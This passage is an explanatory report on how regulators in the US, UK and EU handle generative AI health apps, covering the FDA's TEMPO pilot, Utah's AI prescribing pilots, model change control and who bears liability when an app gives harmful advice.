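Delay also has a downside. A framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

Monitoring can replace a trial for finding rare faults, because it covers far more cases, but not for showing whether an app works. Some people get better without the app, as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial did. A company that monitored only its own users would credit the app with all of their improvement.

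Monitoring also detects a fault only after it has affected someone. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that irritates the skin, since the patient notices and stops using it, but it is much harder to accept for an app that tells someone having a heart attack to rest.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a limited version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a new payment model in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. ACCESS makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions and rewards measured improvement.

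The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out who may join. The manufacturer must have a finished product that counts as a medical device and that the FDA has not authorised for the proposed use. Patients must use the product alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and the product must not pose a potentially serious risk to them. The manufacturer must also have an American legal entity and keep its device records at an FDA-registered site in the United States. Limbic, which is based in London, was still able to join.

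The product must aim to improve outcomes in at least one of four clinical areas.

| Clinical area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, prediabetes, obesity, or overweight with a sign of abdominal obesity |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or artery disease caused by fatty deposits |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic musculoskeletal pain |
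| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety |

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area, so the pilot could take in roughly 40 at most.

A company begins with a short statement that describes its device and lists the rules it wants the FDA not to enforce. The FDA then asks some applicants to provide data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and to give grounds for a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit. This standard is lower than the one for De Novo review.

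If the FDA accepts the company into the pilot, it can agree not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale. It can do the same for some quality management requirements and for the rules on investigational devices, which normally govern studies of unauthorised products. The rules it might not enforce include those on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the committees that check whether a study treats its participants ethically. The FDA decides case by case, so joining the pilot does not automatically release a company from the consent rules.

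In return, the company collects data on how patients fare. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. It also asks for a proposed schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. Six months is a long gap for an app that depressed people talk to every day. Companies must ordinarily report deaths and serious injuries sooner than that, and this duty would still apply unless the FDA agreed to waive it too.

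The FDA "expects" each company to apply eventually for authorisation using the data it has gathered, and discusses a timetable with the company. Until then, the company may offer the device for the agreed use only through ACCESS.

### The products in the pilot

The FDA had admitted four companies by 21 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

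| Company and product | What it does | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Gives guidance based on a glucose sensor and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes | Yes |
| Limbic, Unpacked | Provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through a voice agent | Yes |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps prescribers start and adjust blood pressure medicines | Described only as "AI-assisted", with fixed safety checks |
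| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults with anxiety or depression alongside therapy or medication | Not described as generative |

Dexcom kept its earlier generative feature within the legal category of wellness products, but it intends the pilot product to help screen for diabetes, which makes that product a medical device.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Innolitics therefore goes too far when it reads Limbic's admission to the pilot as the FDA's agreement that there is enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market.

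Limbic has nevertheless published more evidence than the other three. Its patients get scheduled 20-minute phone sessions and can also call at any hour. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. The company excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80.

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry each had one session with a human therapist, a general language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software. The software screens what the patient says, writes tightly limited instructions for the model, and checks each reply before the patient hears it. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the session. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, Limbic's version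 scored 4.5, higher than both the model alone, which scored 3.2, and the human therapists.

This is good evidence that Unpacked can conduct a competent session. The study did not measure whether anyone recovered, and its volunteers were not the Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety who now use the service. Limbic will gather outcome and safety data during the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

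The published F1 score of 0.69 for the component that detects messages about suicide or abuse deserves more attention than the comparison with therapists. F1 combines the share of risky messages that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 95% of risky messages but raises almost as many false alarms as true ones would score about 0.69. So could one that misses three in ten risky messages. The difference could matter greatly to a suicidal user, but the F1 score doesn't show it. Excluding people with known suicidal thoughts lowers the risk, but someone can become suicidal during treatment.

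### Learner plates in the United Kingdom

On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the MHRA introduce "staged authorisation". MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers must display. A new model would first be used under close supervision and strict limits, and would get fuller authorisation if it proved safe and effective in practice.

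Under the conditions in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the manufacturer would work with a suitable partner, such as a healthcare provider that can show it is ready to use AI safely. The manufacturer would also apply extra risk controls and gather the evidence needed for full authorisation. At its March meeting, the Commission had discussed accrediting "AI-ready" providers, which would get new systems earlier.

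These conditions suit a hospital tool better than an app that people download and use at home without a provider's supervision. A symptom checker could enter the scheme through a GP practice or an NHS phone line, but its maker has little reason to apply while it can self-declare the app as Class I. Staged authorisation would therefore make little difference to such apps unless the MHRA also moved them into a higher class. The Commission also wants changes to classification, and thinks some self-declared products may need more oversight than registration before anyone uses them.

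The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting them does not change the law, so existing device rules apply until the government or the MHRA replaces them.

The MHRA already runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test ways of assessing AI devices together. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The second phase looked at systems whose purpose expands over time, at planned updates and monitoring, and at AI in laboratory tests. *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (MHRA, 2026) reports the main lesson from that phase, which is that manufacturers should plan monitoring early and design their tests around the conditions in which people will use the product. Applications for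 a third phase, on monitoring and managing devices after release, opened the day the government published its response.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA or the MHRA by letting AI systems prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one product for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

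The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

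1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Reviewers examine each disagreement between the doctor and the AI and score its risk.
2. The AI issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals and doctors check a random sample.

Doctronic must show consistent safety in one phase before moving to the next. It sends the state detailed monthly reports, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

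On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected to an AI authorising refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day because the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviews every decision. That was a fair answer about the risk to patients in April, but it did not address the later phases, in which a patient can receive the medicine before a doctor has reviewed the case.

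Nolla Health's pilot, approved in October, lets an AI write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

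The agreement relaxes only state rules. Nolla must still obtain any federal permission it needs, so the FDA could treat the prescribing software as an unauthorised medical device despite the agreement with Utah. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a trade group for telehealth companies, has asked for joint federal and state sandboxes. These could bring both sets of rules into one agreement.

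### What 100 or 500 reviews can detect

The formula used earlier for test cases also applies to Nolla's reviews. If the AI makes a serious error in 1% of prescriptions, the chance that the first 100 prescriptions include at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 10%.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 cases | Chance of at least one in 500 cases |
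|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper bound falls to about 0.6%. The first stage can therefore reveal an AI that prescribes badly, but it is too short to show that errors are rare.

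The reviewing doctor will not see every error either. If doctors notice four out of five serious errors, the chance of catching at least one in the first 100 cases at a 1% error rate falls from 63% to 55%. Doctors who have approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may also read the next ten less carefully. And a doctor who checks the record cannot detect a conflict between a medicine and an allergy the patient forgot to mention.

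From the 101st patient on, doctors review prescriptions only after they go out. At a 1% error rate, about four of the 400 patients in the second stage would get a bad prescription before a doctor reviewed it. The doctor can still contact the patient, so a quick review prevents more harm than a slow one.

Doctors can find more errors in the third stage if they check a larger weekly sample. If a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week, or 1,040 a year, and the error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing at least one error in a year is 65%. Reaching 95% would take almost three years. Nolla's agreement runs for 12 months from the day it offers the AI to customers, although the state can extend it. If errors cluster in unusual cases, doctors would find more of them by checking every patient who is pregnant, takes several medicines or gives inconsistent answers, plus a random sample of the rest, than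 by relying on a random sample alone.

These numbers are reasonable for acne creams, because a wrong choice usually causes irritation or wasted time. They would be too small for a blood thinner, where one error in 1,000 prescriptions could kill someone. A state that adapts Nolla's thresholds for another medicine should recalculate them from the harm an error could do.

### When the app or its model changes

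Evidence gathered in stages is useful only if the product stays the same or changes in controlled ways. The FDA's main tool for this is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into device law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for authorisation. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

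This works well for a program that marks nodules on chest scans. Its maker can plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, test it on the same stored scans as before, and release the new version only if it finds at least as many nodules as the old one. But the most important change to a therapy chatbot may be one that its maker did not choose or design.

Suppose the supplier of the chatbot's language model announces that it will retire the model in 90 days. A good plan would already contain a fixed set of emergency conversations, a pass mark, and a trial run with a few closely supervised patients. The company switches to the new model if it passes; otherwise, it must fix the app, move to another model or close the service before the old model is retired. A new FDA submission would probably take longer than 90 days. To protect itself, the company can negotiate a longer notice period or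 run an open model on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw it. It would still have to replace the open model to keep up with newer ones.

Retesting a chatbot is also harder than retesting software that reads scans, because testers cannot simply replay old conversations through a new model. Innolitics expects that a major update may require new sessions with people, which would make testing more expensive. Tests of single components, such as a suicide-risk detector, are easier to reuse.

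Limbic's study examined this problem by testing four foundation models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality when used alone, but their results were much closer together inside Limbic's software. This suggests that the software around a model can reduce the effect of replacing it, and Innolitics thinks the finding could support a change control plan. But a fifth model might perform differently, so the company would still have to test each replacement. Heavy constraints on the model may also stop the app from benefiting when the model improves.

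A supplier may also change a model without retiring it. The app's maker can catch some of these changes by sending the model the same test questions every day and comparing the answers. Monitoring may need to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own software, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The FDA has also asked for comments on letting model suppliers file confidential technical information, which the agency could consult when reviewing devices built on the model. Applied Clinical Trials reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

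In the United Kingdom, the AI Airlock tested change plans and monitoring together in simulated scenarios. Monitoring first showed that a device needed an update, then whether the update had worked. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes the combination as effective for expected maintenance, such as correcting a gradual loss of accuracy. An unannounced change by a supplier is harder to handle, because the device's maker may not know what to look for.

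The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the manufacturer planned and that were part of the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The rule will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

### Objections to early release

Critics object that patients carry the risk while the company gets earlier income and free data. Supporters reply that the pilots exclude the most dangerous uses, that clinicians supervise them, and that some patients would otherwise get no treatment. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, presents Unpacked as a response to the shortage of mental health professionals. The shortage argument is a good one when a patient faces a long wait for therapy, but it is weaker when the patient already has a therapist.

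Releasing an app in stages does not justify leaving patients uninformed. Telling someone that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the app works takes a minute and lets them refuse it. The FDA might have a reason not to require a clinical trial's full consent procedure for a low-risk app used in ordinary care, but it could still require that patients get a short explanation and can freely choose ordinary care without the app.

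The exclusions that protect patients also limit what a pilot can show. If Unpacked does well among people with no suicidal thoughts, that will be little evidence that it is safe for people who have them. Innolitics expects Limbic to begin with lower-risk patients and expand later. Each expansion should require its own evidence, because the pilot left out the higher-risk patients.

Another objection is that companies may neglect monitoring once their product is on sale. The FDA's experience with medicines supports this concern. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs early on condition that their makers confirm the benefit later, and some of the confirming trials ran years late. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received early approval in 2011. In 2019 a larger trial showed that it did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency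 to require that a confirming trial be under way before granting early approval.

Users of a health app may also never learn that its advice was wrong. Someone who stays at home on an app's advice and later goes to hospital may not connect the two. A company that waits for complaints will miss such cases, so it needs to sample conversations and follow up with patients. Limbic has used a language model to score 19,674 conversations, after checking the model's scores against those of clinicians. Automated scoring makes large-scale monitoring affordable, but it measures how well the software conducts a session, not what happens to the patient afterwards.

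Regulators have more influence while a product is in its pilot. A company in TEMPO has a reason to collect good data, because it needs them to sell its product outside ACCESS. That reason is weaker once it has full authorisation. Innolitics notes that the FDA has begun to require monitoring as a condition of some De Novo authorisations, but says it is unclear how the agency will enforce this. The UK Commission recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the Commission, thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

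Pilots can also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Manufacturers in TEMPO agree a timetable with the FDA, but the agency only "expects" them to apply for authorisation and has set no common end date. Utah law allows only temporary relief from the state's rules, but agreements can be extended. Once thousands of patients depend on a service, closing it also causes harm, so officials may extend a pilot again rather than make a difficult decision.

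Supporters can point to the limits on size and Utah's duty to report its findings to the legislature. Those limits would be stronger if the regulator published an end date and a pass mark before the first patient enrolled, and if permission lapsed automatically when a company missed either. The regulator would also need a plan for moving patients to other care, so that permission could lapse without interrupting their treatment.

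## Who answers when an app causes harm

Suppose an American man of 58 opens a symptom checker on a Saturday evening. He types that his chest feels tight, he is sweating and he ate a heavy dinner. The app replies that he probably has indigestion and should rest and call his doctor on Monday. He is having a heart attack, and part of his heart muscle has died by the time he reaches a hospital the next morning. The app's maker rents its language model from another company. The man found the app through his clinic's website and downloaded it from an app store.

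No single American law decides who pays. The man would have to sue under state law, usually for negligence or for a defective product. Regulators could act against the companies without getting him any money. He can't sue the software, because American law doesn't treat AI as a person. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a British taskforce of judges and lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in English law either. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

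### What the maker owes before anyone is hurt

A symptom checker offered to patients is normally a medical device, so its maker has duties long before any harm occurs. The maker must run a quality management system, which since February 2026 has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485. It must also keep a risk file, which for a symptom checker should include the risk that the app reassures a user who is having a heart attack. The maker estimates how likely and how severe that is, adds a safeguard and records evidence that it works. An obvious safeguard is a fixed rule that makes the app display an instruction to call an ambulance whenever a user reports chest tightness and sweating, regardless of the language model's output.

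After release, the maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The maker has only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. It must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but probably would if they happened again. European deadlines are shorter: 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

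Recalling an app usually means correcting it or switching it off. An American maker that does this to reduce a health risk must report it to the FDA within ten working days. If the maker refuses to act and serious harm is reasonably probable, the FDA can order a recall.

The maker of an app outside device law owes much less.

| Duty in the United States | Medical device | App outside device law |
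|---|---|---|
| Documented design, testing and risk file | Required, with exemptions for some low-risk devices | No FDA requirement |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries | To the FDA, within fixed deadlines | No duty to tell the FDA |
| Recall | The FDA can order one | The FDA has no device recall power, though an app store can remove the app |
| Evidence for health claims | Required by the FDA and the FTC | Required by the FTC |
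| Compensation for injured users | State injury law | State injury law |

The man can't sue to enforce the FDA's rules, because Congress left that to the federal government. But his lawyers can ask for the risk file. If the file omits heart attacks, or if the maker identified the danger and released the app without a safeguard, that is strong evidence of carelessness. The maker of a wellness coaching app may have no such file.

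European law also requires device manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. The FDA has no equivalent rule, so an American start-up could lose the man's case and be unable to pay.

### The app's maker and the model's developer

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA made clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, Covington reports. The manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the agency by saying that someone else trained the model. This is reasonable because the manufacturer chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided to offer it to people with chest pain.

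But the maker is then responsible for a component when it may not know what data the developer used or where the model tends to fail. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA may not know either. Hall Render, a law firm, advises makers to check what their contracts say about model versions, audits, notice of updates and help after an incident. A large device company can negotiate these terms, but a small start-up usually has to accept the developer's standard ones, which may not allow its product at all. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If the symptom checker operated under such terms with no professional involved, the developer could argue that the maker had misused the model.

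The FDA's proposed remedy is the "foundation model device master file". The developer would send confidential information about its model directly to the FDA. It could then authorise an app's maker to refer to the file in an application, and the FDA's reviewers would read it without showing it to the maker. According to Hall Render, a file could cover:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
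- the uses it supports, its known limits and the ways it fails
- its scores on health benchmarks, including scores for separate groups of patients
- its safety guardrails, and whether it keeps logs that investigators can audit
- what the developer promises about updates.

Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to drug regulation. The maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug that uses the capsule. The comparison explains the confidentiality well but fits updates less well, because a file goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

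Master files would help the FDA more than the app's maker. If a file showed that the model underrates danger when users play down their symptoms, a reviewer could ask for tests of that weakness. But the maker, which has to write the risk file and answer to injured users, might never learn why the tests were requested. Filing would also be voluntary, and a model developer has little reason to do it unless it wants medical customers. Even then, it may worry that a list of known failures would help someone suing it.

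### Hospitals, developers and shared responsibility

Hospitals and doctors worry that responsibility will fall on them. Vaidya reports that in October 2026 provider groups lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The American Hospital Association had made a similar request a year earlier, in a letter asking the FDA to set risk-based standards for how vendors and developers measure their devices' performance after release (AHA, 2025).

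The FDA's advisers have disagreed about who is accountable for generative devices. At a committee meeting reported by RAPS, some suggested the manufacturers, and others suggested the health systems that deploy them. A few doubted that the FDA should be involved, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national rules, since values are often local.

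Business groups answered the providers only indirectly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to take account of "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when it rates a device's risk. A product would then face lighter requirements if a nurse or doctor checked its output, but its safety would depend partly on that reviewer. This is reasonable if the maker gives reviewers the time and information to catch mistakes. Otherwise, the maker still gets the lighter rating, while the reviewer is blamed for missing mistakes.

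The provider groups are right about a product's design, which a clinic can't change and usually can't inspect. Their argument is weaker for decisions the clinic makes itself. A clinic has made its own mistake if it recommends an adult symptom checker to the parents of newborns, or keeps recommending a symptom checker after several patients report bad advice from it.

The UK's National Commission asked about liability as well as safety in its call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Its final report recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. When a manufacturer sells to a provider, their contract should set out the risk controls each will maintain.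 The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted in HTN).

It also proposed letting the MHRA fine manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk, and sharing early safety warnings faster with healthcare providers and the public, according to AJ Bell's *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*. It was less specific about compensation, asking the health department to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. That recommendation does not itself create a compensation fund or a new right to sue.

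When someone downloads an app at home, there is no contract between a maker and a provider to divide the duties. Sharing responsibility can also make life harder for an injured patient if each company blames another. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, agrees that no single organisation can manage AI's risks. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), it welcomes the Commission's insistence on "clear lines of accountability".

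### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

The man's lawyers would probably sue the app's maker for negligence and for selling a defective product. To prove negligence, he must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. On the defect claim, many states let him win without proving carelessness if he shows that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate. If he challenges the design, he often has to show that a safer one was feasible. He could point to the fixed rule for chest pain, since it is cheap and other companies could testify that they use one.

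Product liability law developed around physical objects, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they consulted an encyclopaedia, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court had earlier treated a faulty aeronautical chart as a product, and it distinguished the chart from the book by comparing the chart to a compass, a tool people use for its technical function. A symptom checker gives advice in words, as the encyclopaedia did, but it also resembles the compass because it uses information about one person's situation to direct what they do next.

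The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Under that approach, the man would have a stronger claim if he argued that the app lacked an emergency rule or failed to ask where the pain had spread than if he argued only that one sentence was wrong.

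The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that it had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only rents out a general model has a better defence. The man would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer helped design the symptom checker. The developer would be easier to sue if it had written medical instructions for the app or tuned the model on the app maker's patient records.

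The parties agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling and other judges do not have to follow it. Other families have brought similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California over ChatGPT's design and warnings. The following month, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products in federal law.

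### The clinic, the app store and the user

The clinic sold nothing, so the man would normally have to prove that it was negligent. A link on a page of "useful apps" is a weak basis for a claim. His case is much stronger if the clinic told patients to use the app instead of its phone line, because the app then replaced a nurse. A court would ask whether the clinic checked that the app was an authorised device and whether it knew of earlier failures.

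The app store's operator is the hardest company to hold liable. It would argue that it neither designed nor sold the symptom checker, and that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from liability for content that others provide. That law gives less protection to the app's maker, whose own software generated the answer, although higher courts have not settled this yet.

The user owes nobody compensation, but his own conduct can reduce what he receives. The maker will point out that he blamed his dinner, left out the pain in his arm and ignored a notice telling him to call an ambulance in an emergency. In most states, a jury that finds him 30% at fault cuts his award by 30%, and in some he gets nothing if he was mostly to blame. He can reply that the maker should have expected this behaviour, and a company that has read the research would find that hard to deny. In the Oxford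 study of chatbots and the public, users routinely left out facts that mattered, and in the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's advice became less urgent when someone played the symptoms down.

An app's terms of service may keep an injured user out of court. Many apps require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and American courts usually enforce such clauses. An arbitrator can award damages, but the decision is often confidential and sets no precedent for other users.

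### When FDA review protects the maker

An app maker may argue that the FDA has already judged its product safe and that a state jury cannot decide otherwise, a defense called preemption. Since 1976, Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a jury's verdict can count as such a requirement.

Whether a patient can sue a device's maker depends on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst during an operation. The Supreme Court rejected the patient's claims about its design and labelling because the FDA had examined that specific design for safety through premarket approval, and the company couldn't change it without permission. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, because the FDA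 mainly checks there whether a device is equivalent to an older one. The Court has not ruled on De Novo devices, whose makers could argue that the special controls are federal requirements that block such claims.

Almost all AI devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, so most of their makers have little protection from lawsuits over design. Premarket approval gives more protection, but a patient can still sue a maker that departed from the approved design. If the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for an app (enforcement discretion), the maker has no approved design to cite in its defense.

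If the FDA adopts its idea of comparing devices with a median clinician, makers may cite that comparison to juries too. Digital Health Insights points out that nobody knows how such a standard would fit with liability for harm. In most states, meeting a federal safety standard is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't rule out liability. An average score also does little to rebut this man's claim, which concerns a single dangerous reply.

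### Europe's rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union has settled much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The new rules cover wellness apps as well as medical devices, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for therapy chatbots.

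Under the directive, the app's maker and the model's developer can both be liable if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. The injured person can then claim the whole sum from either and leave them to divide the cost. The developer is not liable if the fault lay in the app's design or in the maker's instructions.

| Who | United States | European Union, new products |
|---|---|---|
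| App's maker | Negligence, or a defective product if the court accepts that the app is one | Liable for a defect without proof of carelessness |
| Model's developer | Liable mainly if the model is defective or it helped build the app | Liable if a defect in the model made the app defective |
| Clinic | Negligence | National negligence law, or liable as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on the app |
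| App store | Probably protected | Liable only if it appears to supply the app itself and fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month |
| User | Own fault reduces or bars compensation | Own fault can reduce or end compensation |

Proof also becomes easier. If the man lived in Lyon and presented a plausible case, a French court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court would presume that the app was defective if the company refused, or if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, he would only need to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the company would then have to disprove it. The company could not exclude this liability by contract, including through its terms of service.

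A chatbot's maker may still be able to argue that its answers are only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's introductory text likewise excludes information as such. A user injured by following a chatbot's advice can reply that the software processed his symptoms badly, which is a fault in the software. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the directive would hardly apply to software that gives advice, but the court has not yet decided the question.

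### The FTC and health claims

The FTC can act before anyone is injured. A company must have competent and reliable scientific evidence for its health claims before it makes them. In its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which covers apps, the agency generally expects companies to support claimed health benefits with randomised trials in people.

In 2016 the FTC acted against Aura Labs, which sold the Instant Blood Pressure app. Users held a phone to their chest with a finger over the camera, and the company advertised the readings as equal in accuracy to an arm cuff's. *Validation of the Instant Blood Pressure Smartphone App* (Plante et al., 2016) found that the app missed nearly four in five people with high blood pressure. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without evidence and included a judgment of about $596,000, roughly what the app had earned. The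 FTC suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it.

If the maker's ads had called the symptom checker "as accurate as your doctor", the FTC would have a similar case. The case would be harder if the maker had promised little and the app had given a bad answer, because the FTC would then have to show that the product was unfair. A product is unfair if it causes substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Either way, the man might get nothing, because in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main route for recovering consumers' money through the courts, and the agency's other routes are slower and narrower.

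The FTC is now investigating model developers too. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The documents reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation isn't specifically about health, and the FTC has not announced that either company broke the law. But it lets the agency examine general chatbots that the FDA doesn't treat as devices.

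### Can lawsuits replace review before release?

Some people would rather let companies release apps without prior review and make them pay for any harm the apps cause. Review delays good apps along with bad ones, while liability falls only on companies whose apps injure someone. A company also knows its app better than a regulator does, so it can find the cheapest way to make the app safe. People can also sue over wellness apps and general chatbots that no regulator reviews.

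Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risk than regulators do. It fails when a company can't pay for the harm or can expect to escape being sued. Health app companies tend to know more about their apps' risks than regulators do, but they often can't pay for the harm and can often expect to escape being sued.

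Causation is the main reason a maker might escape. The man must usually show that the bad advice more likely than not caused his injury, but heart attacks also injure people who get to hospital quickly. Let r₀ be the risk of death with prompt treatment and r₁ the risk after the delay. Among those who die after bad advice, the share who died because of it is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

A family suing over a death must usually show that the app's advice more likely than not caused it. When the advice delays treatment, the probability exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk of death. Suppose the app tells 100 people with heart attacks to rest. Six would have died even without the delay, but ten die after it. The app has caused four deaths, but each of the ten families can show only a 40% chance that the advice caused theirs. Without better evidence about the individual patient, all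 ten lose. Some states allow partial compensation for a lost chance of survival, though mostly in claims against doctors and hospitals.

The family must also show that the patient relied on the advice and would have gone to hospital if the app had told him to. The saved conversation helps because it records the exact words, whereas a phone call to a nurse might leave no such record, but it doesn't show what he would have done with different advice.

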